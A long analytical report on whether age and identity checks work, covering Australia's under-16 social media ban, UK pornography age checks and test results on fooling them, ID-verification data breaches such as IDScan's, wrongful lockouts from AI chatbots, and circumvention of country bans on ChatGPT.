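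The share of children still using the platforms is also a poor measure of how many stopped, because some would never have used them. Only eSafety and Barnes and colleagues questioned the same children before and after the ban. Bursztyn and colleagues used Australians aged 16 to 18 to estimate what younger teenagers would have done without it. Because 87.1% of the older group used the platforms, they estimated that about 27% of 14- and 15-year-olds had stopped. But use rises with age, and was 81% among 16-year-olds alone. Comparing 15-year-olds (68%) only with 16-year-olds gives about 16%, and even that includes some ordinary difference between the ages. eSafety's before-and-after figures imply about 5%. A reasonable range for the share who stopped in the first four months is therefore 5% to 25%, and the lower end is better supported because eSafety questioned the same children twice.

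### Why some children went back

Social media is worth more to a child whose friends use it. Bursztyn and colleagues asked teenagers banned from social media what share of their peers would have to stay off the platforms before they would stay off too. The average answer was 68%, but they believed only about 30% were staying off.

Bursztyn and colleagues use these answers to estimate that the share of teenagers staying off would settle at about 15%. If 27% are staying off, those who would do so only with a larger share of their peers have a reason to return. Their return lowers the share, which gives others a reason to return, until the share staying off equals the share who are content to stay off at that level. Status adds to the pull, since 44% of respondents thought that teenagers who obeyed the ban were less popular than those who didn't, and only 5% thought them more popular.

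In the revised version of *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026), the share of 14- and 15-year-olds staying off social media fell from about 25% to about 5% within two months, faster than forecast. Bursztyn runs a company that makes tools for limiting screen time, and Duckworth holds shares in it. The company had no part in the research, but their financial interest is relevant to the paper's recommendation of time limits as an alternative to bans.

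Peer pressure of this kind should matter less for chatbots. A chatbot is just as useful to a child whose friends don't use it, so children kept off by an age check would not end up using it for this reason.

### What children did to stay

Many children did not have to get around an age check. About half of those who kept their accounts told eSafety's researchers that no platform had checked their age, according to FBC News. Others said their account already listed them as 16 or older, or that the check had judged them to be over the age limit. In the Pureprofile survey, only 31% of children had ever had a face scan, and close to half of those had passed as older than 16.

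eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* criticised platforms for doing too little to stop under-16s opening new accounts. The regulator has been investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. To win a penalty it must prove that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, and the presence of children is not enough to prove that. At the end of July the investigations were still open.

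Barnes and colleagues asked about children's own behaviour and found that only 2% to 3% of under-16s had used a VPN or similar tool. Fake accounts (15% to 19%), other people's accounts (9% to 29%) and private browsers (6% to 11%) were all more common. Bursztyn and colleagues give a figure of 30% for VPNs in a passage on the most common workarounds. But their survey appears to have asked whether respondents knew of ways that "people your age" get around the ban, so the 30% is probably the share who knew that others used VPNs.

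A small study, *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues, 2026), explains why. It drew on five focus groups with 15 young people aged 12 to 16, held in the ten weeks or so after the ban began. The participants knew about VPNs but had not needed them, because simpler methods worked. Some had given a false age, opened another account or relied on someone older. Several had never been asked for anything, and a few had lost an account and got it back within days. Fifteen volunteers, two of them already 16, are too few to show how common any of this was. Their accounts do show that the 2% to 3% is not an upper limit, since more children might turn to VPNs if the easier routes closed.

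Hardly any of these children had moved to other apps. No one in the focus groups had switched to Lemon8, which the media had expected to benefit, and a 12-year-old said "there's no kind of alternate version of TikTok". In the survey by Barnes and colleagues, about as many children had cut their time on social media not covered by the ban as had increased it, but more had increased their use of messaging apps (20–54%) than had cut it (3–13%).

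Other surveys suggest that some children have moved to other platforms. Pureprofile reported that children were switching to services such as YouTube Kids and Discord. In a January YouGov poll, which Bursztyn and colleagues cite, a substantial minority of Australian parents had noticed a move to other platforms. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that nearly 22% of children in eSafety's evaluation were on Pinterest, which the ban does not cover. That figure alone does not show how many of them had joined since December.

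The ban does not seem to have sent children to chatbots either. Holt reports no statistically significant change in their use of AI chatbots. Barnes and colleagues found that between 23% and 40% of participants, depending on age, said they had spent less time with AI companions since the ban, while 8% to 12% said they had spent more. These figures include 16-year-olds, whom the ban does not affect, so something else may have caused the decline.

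Few children moved to other services in a country where most could keep using the ones they had. More would probably move if the age checks worked. Substitution was also higher when Pornhub blocked access from whole US states and its rivals stayed open.

### Stricter checks in the UK

Britain has a stricter rule for pornography. Since July 2025, the Online Safety Act has required services that publish it to keep under-18s out with "highly effective" age checks. A visitor's own statement of age does not count, according to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026). Acceptable methods include an age estimate from the face, a credit card check and a digital identity service.

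Visits to some pornography sites then fell by about 25% to 40%, according to third-party web data collected in *Age assurance for online sexual content*. Barnes and colleagues cite a range of 30% to 50% and contrast it with the small changes in Australia. But researchers in Australia asked children what they did, while the British figures count visits from people of all ages. Like the US search data, the British figures cannot distinguish people who stopped visiting from those who moved to other sites or used a VPN.

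Almost all of these visitors are adults. Ford estimates that the US has 25 adult viewers for every teenage one. If the same ratio holds in the UK and teenagers visit about as often as adults, total visits would fall by only 4% if every teenager stopped. A fall of a third is good evidence that many adults dislike age checks, but poor evidence of whether children stopped visiting.

VPN figures have the same weakness. Barnes and colleagues mention rises in subscriptions of more than 1,000% in some cases, and *A Timely Exploratory Study of Young Adults' Psychosexual Responses* cites a rise of over 1,400% in registrations. Neither figure has a starting number, so the rise could represent many people or few. VPN companies also don't know how many of their new customers are children. The young adults in the *Exploratory Study* described responses ranging from avoiding the checked sites to using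 a VPN, but all of them were old enough to pass the check.

In June 2026 the British government announced that it would follow Australia and ban under-16s from social media, with some additional restrictions. If it requires the same standard of age check as it does for pornography, the ban will be a much better test of effective age checks on children than Australia's has been so far.

### How well do the checks themselves hold up?

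Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026), security researchers at the Politecnico di Milano, tested age checks directly in *X-rated Compliance Theater*. They merged lists of the 100 adult sites with the most traffic in each of Italy, Germany, France and the UK, and kept 154 sites that publish pornography. They visited every site as if from each of the four countries.

| Country | Sites with an age check, out of 154 | Share |
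|---|---|---|
| UK | 69 | 45% |
| France | 38 | 25% |
| Germany | 7 | 5% |
| Italy | 4 | 3% |

All four countries require checks. The list mixes sites popular in different countries, so some sites without a check in the UK may have few British visitors. But the researchers also found gaps among the most visited sites in the UK.

The researchers also tried to defeat the checks. The sites used 15 outside companies to establish age. Ten of these estimate it from a selfie, and each of the ten was fooled by at least one method. Five failed against the simplest kind of attempt, which a teenager could make with ordinary devices, and nine failed against a more technical kind. Four of the eight companies that accept identity documents approved an obvious fake. Several people can also share one verified account. Of the 15 sites where the researchers could test this, 13 let two devices on different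 networks stream from the same account at the same time.

Only one of the 154 sites appeared to detect and block VPNs. Two others asked every visitor for proof of age, whatever country they seemed to be in. The remaining 151 either had no check or dropped it for visitors who appeared to come from a country without an age-check law.

These rates show what adults who test security for a living can achieve with up to three attempts at each method. They don't measure how many 14-year-olds try to get past a check, or how many give up after one refusal. The two Australian surveys that asked children about their own behaviour found that the most common workarounds were much cruder than anything the Milan researchers needed, because the platforms rarely required more.

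### Is a leaky check still worth having?

Supporters of age checks argue that the checks can be worthwhile without stopping everyone. The age-check industry compares them to speed limits. The Australian government defended its social media ban by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Lavermicocca and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection to their own tests, that regulators may only want to reduce incidental or low-effort access. They reply that a weak check reduces adults' privacy whether or not it protects anyone.

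There is fairly good evidence that age checks reduce casual use. British visits fell by a quarter or more although nearly every site could be reached through a VPN, so a small obstacle changed many adults' habits. Some Australian children also stopped at the first obstacle, so even a weak check would have kept them out. One 13-year-old in the focus groups did not attempt the face check because she didn't know whether her parents would allow it. Another assumed she would not look old enough and thought the rule probably had a reason.

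Age checks that can be bypassed may plausibly still prevent children from coming across pornography by accident, but none of the Australian or British figures measure this. A check can also only prevent accidental exposure on a site that has one, and in Italy 150 of the 154 sites did not. Accidental exposure is less relevant to AI, since a child rarely opens a chatbot by accident. For chatbots, the case for checks that can be bypassed depends on casual users who would not bother to get past them.

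Critics argue that a check children can get around teaches them to evade rules. The focus groups give this some support. Participants had picked up workarounds from friends, at school and on social media itself, and treated them as common knowledge. But the most basic workaround, giving a false age, was older than the ban. Platforms already had a minimum age of 13, and several children were used to lying about theirs. Nansen and colleagues did not follow the children to see whether they went on to get around other rules, so the ban may have spread the habit or only revealed it. In *Young People's Perspectives on Age Verification for Online Pornography in Australia*, whose respondents were older and answered before any check existed, 75 of 257 thought that young people would easily get past checks on adult sites.

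There is firmer evidence that the ban made some children's use harder for adults to see. In eSafety's evaluation, parents of girls and of children aged 10 to 12 had become less aware of their children's social media use. If a 13-year-old passes as an adult, the platform also has no reason to give her the protections it keeps for minors. Similarly, a child who passes as an adult on a chatbot with a restricted version for teenagers would get the unrestricted version. That would raise harm on the gated service itself, which would be missed by a calculation that includes only people who leave.

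Which effect is larger depends on how many children a check turns away and how many it pushes to hide their use. In Australia, around one user in twenty had stopped after three or four months by eSafety's measure, while 15% to 19% of under-16s in the BMJ study were using a fake account. Some of them surely had one before December, so the BMJ figure overstates what the ban caused. On these figures, a check that mostly asks children their age does little good and may do some harm. According to BMJ Group, Amrit Kaur Purba warned in an editorial on the study against judging the policy by such a poor implementation. New York's chatbot law avoids the worst of this weakness because operators may not accept a user's own word that they are an adult.

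The strongest remaining defence of the Australian ban is its possible effect on children who have not yet joined social media. Cornell compares it to Britain's new tobacco law, which will never allow anyone born from 2009 onwards to buy cigarettes, and argues that success means a generation for whom early social media use never becomes normal. Children in the focus groups thought similarly, with one saying of younger children that "if you didn't have it, you wouldn't really care". In an early sign of such a shift, eSafety found that the share of children who felt they were missing out by not having social media fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Bursztyn and colleagues found the opposite among 14- and 15-year-olds, who mostly drifted back to social media. Barnes and colleagues planned to question their participants again this December, and eSafety will publish results until 2028, but a child who was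 eight when the ban began will not turn 13 until about 2030.

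## What do identity checks cost the people who go through them?

Most people who go through an identity check are adults with nothing to hide, and even a check that works well has drawbacks for them. Thieves may steal the documents users submit. The check may wrongly lock users out, or they may give up a useful service because they refuse to be checked.

### The IDScan breach

On 31 August 2026 a new user on Exploit, a Russian cybercrime forum, advertised a service called Nexus that sold scans of identity documents. The security journalist Brian Krebs (2026) heard of it that day because the seller was offering Krebs's Virginia driving licence as a free sample. Nexus listed more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada, more than 10 million identity cards, over 3 million travel documents and at least 579,000 medical cards.

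The sellers wrote that they had been copying the data from "a major identity verification company" for over a year and were still copying it. Krebs found support for much of this. A blank search returned about 11.5 million pages with about 15 results each, which fits the advertised total, and the number of licences grew by nearly 400,000 in a day.

To find the source, Krebs asked more than a dozen friends and relatives for permission to look them up. Nexus had the licences of nine, all of whom had been travelling on or near the date stamped on their scans. Several had rented cars from Hertz. Krebs and his mother had handed their licences to the same Hertz agent, and their scans were stamped seconds apart. The privacy researcher Zach Edwards had not rented a car, but the stamp on his scan matched a trip to Las Vegas on which a cannabis dispensary had scanned his licence. Hertz and the dispensary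 chain were both clients of IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that runs more than 21 million checks a month.

The scans that Krebs could trace all came from counters in physical businesses, not from online age checks. The case shows that a large store of ID scans can be breached, but not how often websites' age checks leak.

IDScan confirmed a breach on 4 September in a notice on its website. The page included an instruction for search engines not to list it, according to The Record's *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*. In the current version, *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026), the company says the intrusion lasted from 4 April to 2 September and affected only one product, VeriScan, and that it knows of no misuse of the data. IDScan told the attorney general of Illinois that 13 to 15 million people were affected, according to *IDScan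 confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026). It did not explain how it reached that estimate, and it had not seen all the stolen data because the thieves were charging for it.

If both totals were right, victims would average more than ten licence scans each on Nexus. Regular dispensary customers might have that many, but the average victim probably doesn't. Fifteen million people is also only about one adult in twenty across the two countries, yet Krebs found nine victims among little more than a dozen acquaintances. People who know Krebs may travel more than most, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the company's estimate is low.

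Hertz scanned Krebs's licence in June 2025, ten months before the intrusion that IDScan has confirmed, so either the thieves got in earlier or IDScan still had the scan when they arrived. Copying every check the company ran in the five months of that intrusion would have given them only about 105 million scans, so they must also have taken older ones or been inside for longer.

Krebs quotes Larry Baldwin, a researcher at the security firm Cybera, on how thieves could use the scans to open lines of credit, since lenders accept a driving licence as proof of identity. The photographs could also expose people who are hiding, such as those who have fled a violent partner, because face-matching software can find them under a new name. Many records included infrared and ultraviolet images, which show the security features that scanners look for. Forgers could use these images to make licences that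 pass automated checks, so a leak from one identity check can weaken others and supply the trade in verified accounts.

Nexus went offline hours after Krebs's first report. Nobody knows how many scans it had sold by then.

### Discord and IDMerit

A smaller theft involved checks more like the age gates on chatbots. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that hackers had broken into a customer-support contractor and might have exposed ID photographs of about 70,000 users who had appealed against a decision about their age. Estimating age from a face scan or behaviour may require no documents, but people whose age is misjudged often have to send one to correct the mistake, so they bear most of the risk of a leak.

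The evidence for a much larger exposure is weak. The news site Cybernews reported that a researcher had found an unprotected database with about a billion identity records, and it linked the database to the verification company IDMerit. In *1B identity records exposed in ID verification data leak*, a Hacker News discussion that the user robtherobber started in March 2026, commenters quoted IDMerit's reply that its systems "have never been compromised" and that it does not store customer data. IDMerit also said that the researcher had asked for money when it requested proof. But Cybernews published screenshots with user names that seem to refer to IDMerit, and said that the database was closed a day after Cybernews contacted the company.

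Even if Cybernews is right that outsiders could have read the database, that does not mean anyone copied it. A billion records would cover far fewer than a billion people, because each new check or change of address can create another record. An estimate of harm should include the IDScan and Discord cases, where both companies confirmed that intruders got in, but not the IDMerit claim.

### What makes a store of documents risky

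Scans can be stolen only if someone has kept them. By default, IDScan keeps every record for new customers, according to its support page *Data collection and retention*. In a follow-up, *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*, Krebs (2026) found that only businesses on the more expensive plans could delete scans on a schedule. Those on the cheapest plan could choose to collect nothing, but if they collected scans, they kept them indefinitely.

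Krebs also cites a study of 26 vendors by The Industry Group, which follows the market for ID-scanning equipment. Ten of the 26 published nothing about how long they keep images. Published periods vary widely. SheerID's *Data retention and privacy settings* gives seven days after review as the standard for uploaded documents. Entrust keeps biometric data for up to 365 days, or less if the client asks. Plaid, which checks identities for financial apps, keeps the data by default for as long as the business remains its customer.

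The kind of data a vendor stores matters as much as how long the vendor keeps it. A thief can use a colour scan of both sides of a licence to impersonate its owner, but has almost no use for a record that someone was over 18 on a certain day.

Businesses also tend to share vendors. IDScan had about 120 staff and roughly 4,000 customers, so by breaking into one company the thieves reached the customers of thousands. After the breach, IDScan restricted the connections that its clients' accounts used, which Whittaker reads as a possible clue to how the thieves got in. If they did get in that way, each client's account was another possible route to the same data.

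Deleting scans does not protect people whose documents are checked while an intruder has access to the system. IDScan runs about 700,000 checks a day, so the 400,000 licences that Nexus added in 24 hours would be more than half of a day's traffic, though some may have been older scans that the thieves had not yet uploaded.

Laws often require businesses to scan IDs without requiring them to delete the scans. According to Krebs, Illinois makes cannabis dispensaries scan every customer's ID and sets no limit on how long they may keep the image. Texas has a one-year limit on keeping face geometry, but it does not cover a photograph of a licence. Arizona is one of the few states whose age-check law forbids keeping the evidence, though only for adult websites. New York's chatbot law is stricter than most because it requires immediate deletion.

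### Who holds Claude users' documents

Anthropic does not copy the images that its vendor Persona holds, but it can view them through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. According to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*, the data may include the user's ID number, date of birth, photograph or video, and a template of their facial geometry. Users can replace a stolen licence, but they cannot change their facial geometry if the template is stolen.

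Anthropic calls itself the data controller, which means it decides how Persona may use the data and how long Persona keeps it. Persona likewise says in *Your identity matters. So does your privacy* that it acts on its clients' instructions, keeps data for as long as their policies and the law require, and refers people who want their data deleted to the client. Both companies rule out using the documents to train AI models, and Persona says it does not sell them.

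Anthropic has not said how long Persona keeps the images. Its spokesperson did not answer when TechCrunch asked, the Miami Herald reports, whereas the games platform Roblox, another Persona client, says it deletes users' images "immediately" after processing. Anthropic used to tell users on its help page that Persona had to delete their data within limits Anthropic had set, but the current version omits this. The contract may not have changed, but users now have one less public commitment to hold the companies to.

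Claude users are still better informed than someone renting a car, who usually can't tell which company scanned their licence. None of the breaches described above involved Persona or Anthropic. In November, six members of Congress wrote to Persona, IDScan and three other verification companies asking how they store and share data, and whether they had lost government IDs in the past year. Persona declined to comment on the letter (Otto, 2026, *Bipartisan lawmakers press ID verification companies on Nexus breach*).

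### Breach cost per person checked

To weigh leaks against a gate's benefits, they need a common unit, such as the expected loss for each person who goes through the check. An image is at risk if an intruder breaks in while the vendor is storing it, or is already inside when the person is checked. If T is the number of years the vendor keeps the image and d is the number of years an intruder stays unnoticed, the image is at risk for T + d years. With break-ins at an average rate of r a year:

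chance that the image is stolen = 1 − e^(−r × (T + d))

expected cost per person = chance of theft × chance that a stolen image is misused × loss when it is

The example below assumes that r is 3%, because one large confirmed theft in 2026 among a few dozen vendors is about that rate. It sets d at 0.42 years, the five months that IDScan has admitted, and assumes that the intruder copies everything. It also assumes that criminals misuse one stolen image in 100 and that each misuse costs the victim $1,000 in money and time, which averages $10 per stolen image. The misuse rate and the cost per misuse are guesses, because nobody has published the losses of IDScan's victims.

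| How long the vendor keeps the image | Chance of theft | Expected cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes it at once | 1.2% | $0.12 |
| 7 days | 1.3% | $0.13 |
| 1 year | 4.2% | $0.42 |
| 10 years | 27% | $2.70 |

Deleting files promptly removes most of the cost. The remaining 12 cents comes from people who are checked while an intruder is inside the system, and it would be close to zero if the intruder could reach only stored files. Anthropic has not stated its retention policy, so Claude's checks could fall in any row.

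The estimated cost rises in proportion to the guesses behind it. If criminals misused one image in ten, one year's storage would cost $4.20 per person. Most of the people checked may also not be the ones a gate is meant to stop. If an age gate checks 25 adults for every teenager, the ratio Ford estimated for pornography in the US, the one-year cost comes to about $11 per teenager.

These sums are small compared with the value of a service that someone uses every day. But they are averages, and a few people bear nearly all of the loss. For someone hiding from a violent former partner, a leaked photograph and address could do far more harm than losing $1,000.

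The model's estimate of the harm from one more check may also be too high. A thief who already stole a copy of someone's licence from a car rental company gains little from a second copy. The new information would be the selfie, the face template, and the fact that the person uses a particular chatbot.

### People whom a check wrongly shuts out

Some people have no document that an identity check will accept. Anthropic rejects digital, damaged, expired and temporary paper IDs, so someone who has just lost a wallet may be unable to pass the check until a replacement arrives. The World Bank has estimated that around 850 million people have no official identification, though most live in poor countries and few of them are likely to be paying for an AI model. No AI company has said how many of its users lack an accepted document.

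Others have a valid document and still fail. Biometric Update's *High IDV failure rates shown by Intellicheck research reveal fraud targets* (2026) reports that 2.15% of the IDs that the vendor Intellicheck checked in 2025 did not pass. The article treats these as likely fraud attempts, but the reasons Anthropic lists for failed checks are innocent, including a blurry photograph, an expired ID and a technical fault. If one in ten of Intellicheck's failures involved a genuine customer, an identity check with the same failure rate would wrongly reject about 2,000 people in every million. Anthropic lets people try several times and then contact support, so fewer would stay locked out.

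Checks can also be hard to use for people with low vision. On AppleVis, a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, one user with low vision wrote in *Help with age verification* that Claude's age check offered a code that had to be scanned from a second device. They got in with a laptop and the age-check app Yoti, but only because they could see well enough to find the code on the screen. They planned to keep the Yoti account to avoid face checks, which they found difficult.

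Adults wrongly flagged as minors are probably the largest group, because age estimates cover far more people than document checks do. Suppose 3% of a chatbot's users are under 18, and its software flags 90% of them and 1% of adults. Among a million users, it would flag 27,000 minors and 9,700 adults, so about a quarter of the people flagged would be adults.

How much such a mistake affects someone depends on what the company does next. ChatGPT moves the person to a version for teenagers, keeps the account open and prompts them to verify their age, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. A misjudged adult loses some features until they prove their age. In other cases, OpenAI deactivates the accounts of people who miss a deadline to verify their age, and its help page *My account was deactivated because I didn't verify my age in time* warns that processing may take a few days.

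Claude is only open to adults and has no version for teenagers. In some US states, app stores must now verify users' ages and pass the result to app developers. According to *Minimum age requirement access restriction*, if Apple's or Google's store wrongly lists an adult as a minor, Claude's mobile app locks that person out, and Anthropic cannot correct the record. The user has to persuade the app store to correct it.

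Chinese users have complained of the same mistake. TMTPost's *Claude封号简史*, a short history of Claude account closures, describes a user who lost an account after more than a year because the system judged them to be under 18. The user joked that being banned for being Chinese would at least have counted as a natural death, since Anthropic does not serve mainland China and could have closed the account anyway.

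The cause is harder to establish for the Russian passport holders who lost access to Claude just after an identity check. Tech Times UK describes similar complaints from people in Georgia and Armenia with Russian documents. One shared a message, apparently from Anthropic, saying that automated systems had found many signs of policy violations and that staff had reviewed them. Nobody has confirmed that the message is genuine, and Anthropic has not explained the suspensions.

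If the message is genuine, the passport may have had nothing to do with the closure. Anthropic has said it sends checks to accounts it has already flagged, so many would close soon after a check whatever passport the owner held. That would not explain why the complaints come from Russians in particular, though that may be because reporters were looking for Russian cases. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing closure rates by nationality for the users it checks.

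People who think Anthropic was wrong can appeal, but they must log in to the closed account to reach the form. *Safeguards warnings and appeal* also carries an undated notice that replies are taking longer than normal. A slow appeal can be expensive for someone who uses Claude for work, even if it succeeds. The New Zealand subscriber with a Russian passport had paid for another subscription period two days before the suspension.

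### People who refuse to verify

AI companies have not published how many users leave when asked for ID. Pornography sites report very high refusal rates, but these are a poor guide to how many Claude or ChatGPT users would refuse, because those users have more to lose by leaving.

Some people object strongly to identity checks on AI. In a Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's help page, one subscriber wrote that a US-based check through Persona was probably enough to make them stop using Claude. According to an AI summary reported by Biometric Update, users in a Reddit thread overwhelmingly opposed Anthropic's new privacy policy. People who uploaded a passport without complaint had less reason to post, so these threads cannot show how common such objections are. They also don't show how many of the people who threatened to leave did so.

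Some people object to the company holding the data. Founders Fund, a venture capital firm co-founded by the Trump supporter Peter Thiel, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, replied that Thiel is not on the board and has no role in the company. Discord chose Persona for age checks earlier this year and dropped it after users protested. The same check might therefore lose fewer people if a vendor they trusted ran it.

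Refusals are also unevenly spread, because the people a leak would harm most have the most reason to refuse. They include people in hiding and people who ask a chatbot about an illness, an abusive partner or their immigration status. Anthropic promises not to share verification data, but it makes an exception for valid legal demands, as it must. Some people will pass the check and then stop asking sensitive questions because their legal name is now attached to the account. A company that counts only completed checks would record them as successes, although they have lost part of what they used the service for.

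### What the verification industry replies

Supporters of checks answer that the industry can keep them and still remove most of these burdens, mainly by storing less data. Persona offers a service called Checkpoint that tells the client only whether someone meets an age threshold, and when Discord ended its trial, Persona said it deleted the data immediately, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vague Age Verification Laws Fuel Surge in ID Tech Vendors*. CLEAR, another company that received the lawmakers' letter, replied that its members can delete their data at any time. In the worked example, going from ten years' storage to none cuts the expected cost by about 95%, which supports storing less.

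Users cannot see whether a company has deleted their data. IDScan offered clients a way to store nothing from a scan, but millions of people's documents were still there to steal. The Industry Group expects vendors to reverse their pricing, so that clients pay extra to keep images rather than to delete them. That would help more than a promise to delete, because businesses would save money by choosing the safest option for their customers.

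Another remedy is to estimate age on the user's own phone, so that the photograph never leaves it and there is no central store for thieves to steal from. Discord's users had objected to checks that ran elsewhere. Checks on the phone are less accurate, because the company has to trust a device that the person being checked controls. People whom the software misjudges may also still have to send a document. Digital credentials that prove an age without revealing a name could avoid some of these problems.

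The industry also points to outside audits. In Britain, the Age Check Certification Scheme tests vendors' accuracy and data handling, and ID.me told CyberScoop that it meets the federal government's security standards as a supplier to 24 agencies. An auditor can catch a vendor that keeps scans it promised to delete, which users cannot do. But auditors check a company's systems only at intervals, and IDScan learned of an intrusion lasting at least five months only when outsiders, including the FBI, told it.

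## Do people barred from an AI model find a way back to it?

People who fail an identity check, refuse it, or live in a country that an AI company does not serve may try to use the model anyway. Most of the direct evidence on how many succeed comes from country bans, because OpenAI has blocked some countries since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, while document checks began only in 2025. The early bans were weaker barriers than a passport check, since a new user needed an internet address and a phone number in a permitted country but no identity document. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 provides no evidence on this question, because Anthropic closed those models to everyone.

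### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over how OpenAI collected personal data, and Italians got it back on 28 April. The evidence is dated, since ChatGPT was four months old and far weaker than today's models. But it is still the cleanest test available, because people in neighbouring countries kept their access throughout.

Three weeks into Italy's ChatGPT ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They used daily Google searches about VPNs in 25 EU countries and a synthetic control to estimate how much Italians would have searched for VPNs without the ban. Italian searches were 52.2 points above the estimate on the first working day of the ban and averaged 20.6 points above it over the working week. These are points on Google's scale of search interest, so they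 do not show what share of Italians looked for a VPN.

The rise faded within about three days. Kreitmeir and Raschky think people had found what they needed by then, but some may have lost interest, as with the VPN searches that followed Pornhub's blocks.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Tor, a free network that hides a user's address by passing traffic through a chain of other computers. The number of Italians using its ordinary entry points barely changed. The number using its unlisted ones, which firewalls find harder to recognise, was about 9.4% higher than expected over the week. That fits people trying to reach a blocked service, but Tor is a niche tool, so the rise could be a small number of people. They had no daily data on VPN use.

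### Did Italian programmers keep working as before?

Work output is another sign of whether people got around the ban, since it should have suffered if they didn't. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared about 1,800 Italian programmers with about 6,400 in Austria and France on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They counted releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can install. On the first two working days of the ban, releases fell by about half among Italians who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. Over the next three working days in the study, the gap between them and the Austrian and French programmers was close to zero. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that the programmers had lost time looking for a way around the ban and then found one.

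The quick recovery in releases is weak evidence that programmers found a way back to ChatGPT. Releases are rare, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall in releases runs from about a tenth to about nine-tenths. Overall activity did not fall, and programmers who listed no organisation released as much as before. Those who did fall behind may have caught up by working without ChatGPT, as they had until a few months earlier.

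Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which added Spain to the comparison and followed more than 36,000 programmers from four working days before the ban to four working days after it. They found no significant overall change in how much Italians produced, although Italians were about a third less likely to close an issue, GitHub's word for a reported bug or request. Programmers with newer accounts produced slightly more than expected, perhaps because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down.

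*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a third study, covers a longer period, tracking 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. It measures productivity as the total of new projects, code changes and requests to merge code. During the ban, productivity in Italy was 6.4% lower than expected based on France and Portugal. After the ban ended, it was within 1% of the expected level.

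| Study of the Italian ban | Programmers | Period | Effect on Italians' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | About 8,200 | First two working days, then three more | Releases by programmers with an organisation down about 50%, then back to normal |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | About 36,000 | Four working days before and after | No significant overall change |
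| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | 16 weeks | Down 6.4% during the ban, normal afterwards |

The rebound once the ban ended is the best sign that some people lost access to ChatGPT, since lifting the ban would have changed little if nearly everyone had got back in within days. But the weekly estimates are noisy. Italian output was 8% below the expected level in the first week of the ban, then 3%, 1% and 7% below, which is not the steady recovery that spreading circumvention would produce. The quarter of users with the newest accounts lost about 15% of their output and had not fully recovered a month after the ban ended, so something besides the ban may also have held them back.

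The 6.4% fall in output suggests, on a rough calculation, that many ChatGPT users did not get around the ban. Bonabi and colleagues cite a field experiment in which programmers with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, completed about 26% more tasks. If ChatGPT raised its users' output as much, losing it would cut a programmer's output by about 21%, and a 6.4% fall across all programmers would mean that about three in ten had lost it. If half of Italian programmers were using ChatGPT in March 2023, around six in ten of those users went without it and the rest got back in. If only three in ten were using it, nearly all of them went without. Nobody knows what share of Italian programmers used ChatGPT, and it may have helped them more or less than Copilot would.

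The studies disagree about VPNs. Bonabi and colleagues concluded that VPNs had not mattered much because they got similar estimates using only the first week of the ban, when they assumed few people had yet turned to VPNs. But searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day, so circumvention may have spread fastest that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, which is a better reason to expect modest VPN use among programmers.

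The two papers also differ on which other chatbots Italians could use during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues give release dates that contradict this, July 2023 for Bard in the EU and May 2024 for Claude in Europe. If Bonabi and colleagues are right, Italians who wanted a general chatbot had few substitutes, and so had a stronger reason to get around the ban than people have now.

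### Scientists in barred countries

Countries where OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT provide a longer test. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for signs of ChatGPT use in scientific writing, including from China, Russia and Iran. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers had ChatGPT polish abstracts written before it existed, then trained four standard classifiers to tell the originals from the polished versions. They counted an abstract as ChatGPT-assisted if the classifiers' average estimated probability of ChatGPT use was above 50%.

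The researchers tested the detector on 70 papers whose authors had declared using AI, along with older papers from the same journals, and it did better than two commercial detectors. Other detectors tend to mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI text, but this one's error rate was not significantly higher for authors in barred countries. It wrongly flagged between 2% and 4.5% of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release.

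Bao and colleagues then applied it to about 340,000 preprints, papers posted online before a journal has accepted them. By August 2023 it marked about 12.6% of abstracts. The figure was 11.07% in countries with legal access and 22.29% in China. A preprint counted as coming from a barred country only if none of its authors had legal access, so these scientists could not have asked a co-author in a permitted country. The higher use in China appeared before Baidu opened Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese chatbot, to the general public at the end of August.

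Bao and colleagues conclude that geographical restrictions on ChatGPT have been ineffective in science. Their evidence does show that many Chinese scientists got around them. Even after allowing for false alarms, about a fifth of Chinese preprints had passed through a model that their authors were not supposed to have. But how much the restrictions reduced use depends on how many scientists would have used ChatGPT if it had been open to them. The restrictions prevented only about a tenth of that use if 25% of Chinese abstracts would otherwise have involved ChatGPT, but almost half if 40% would have.

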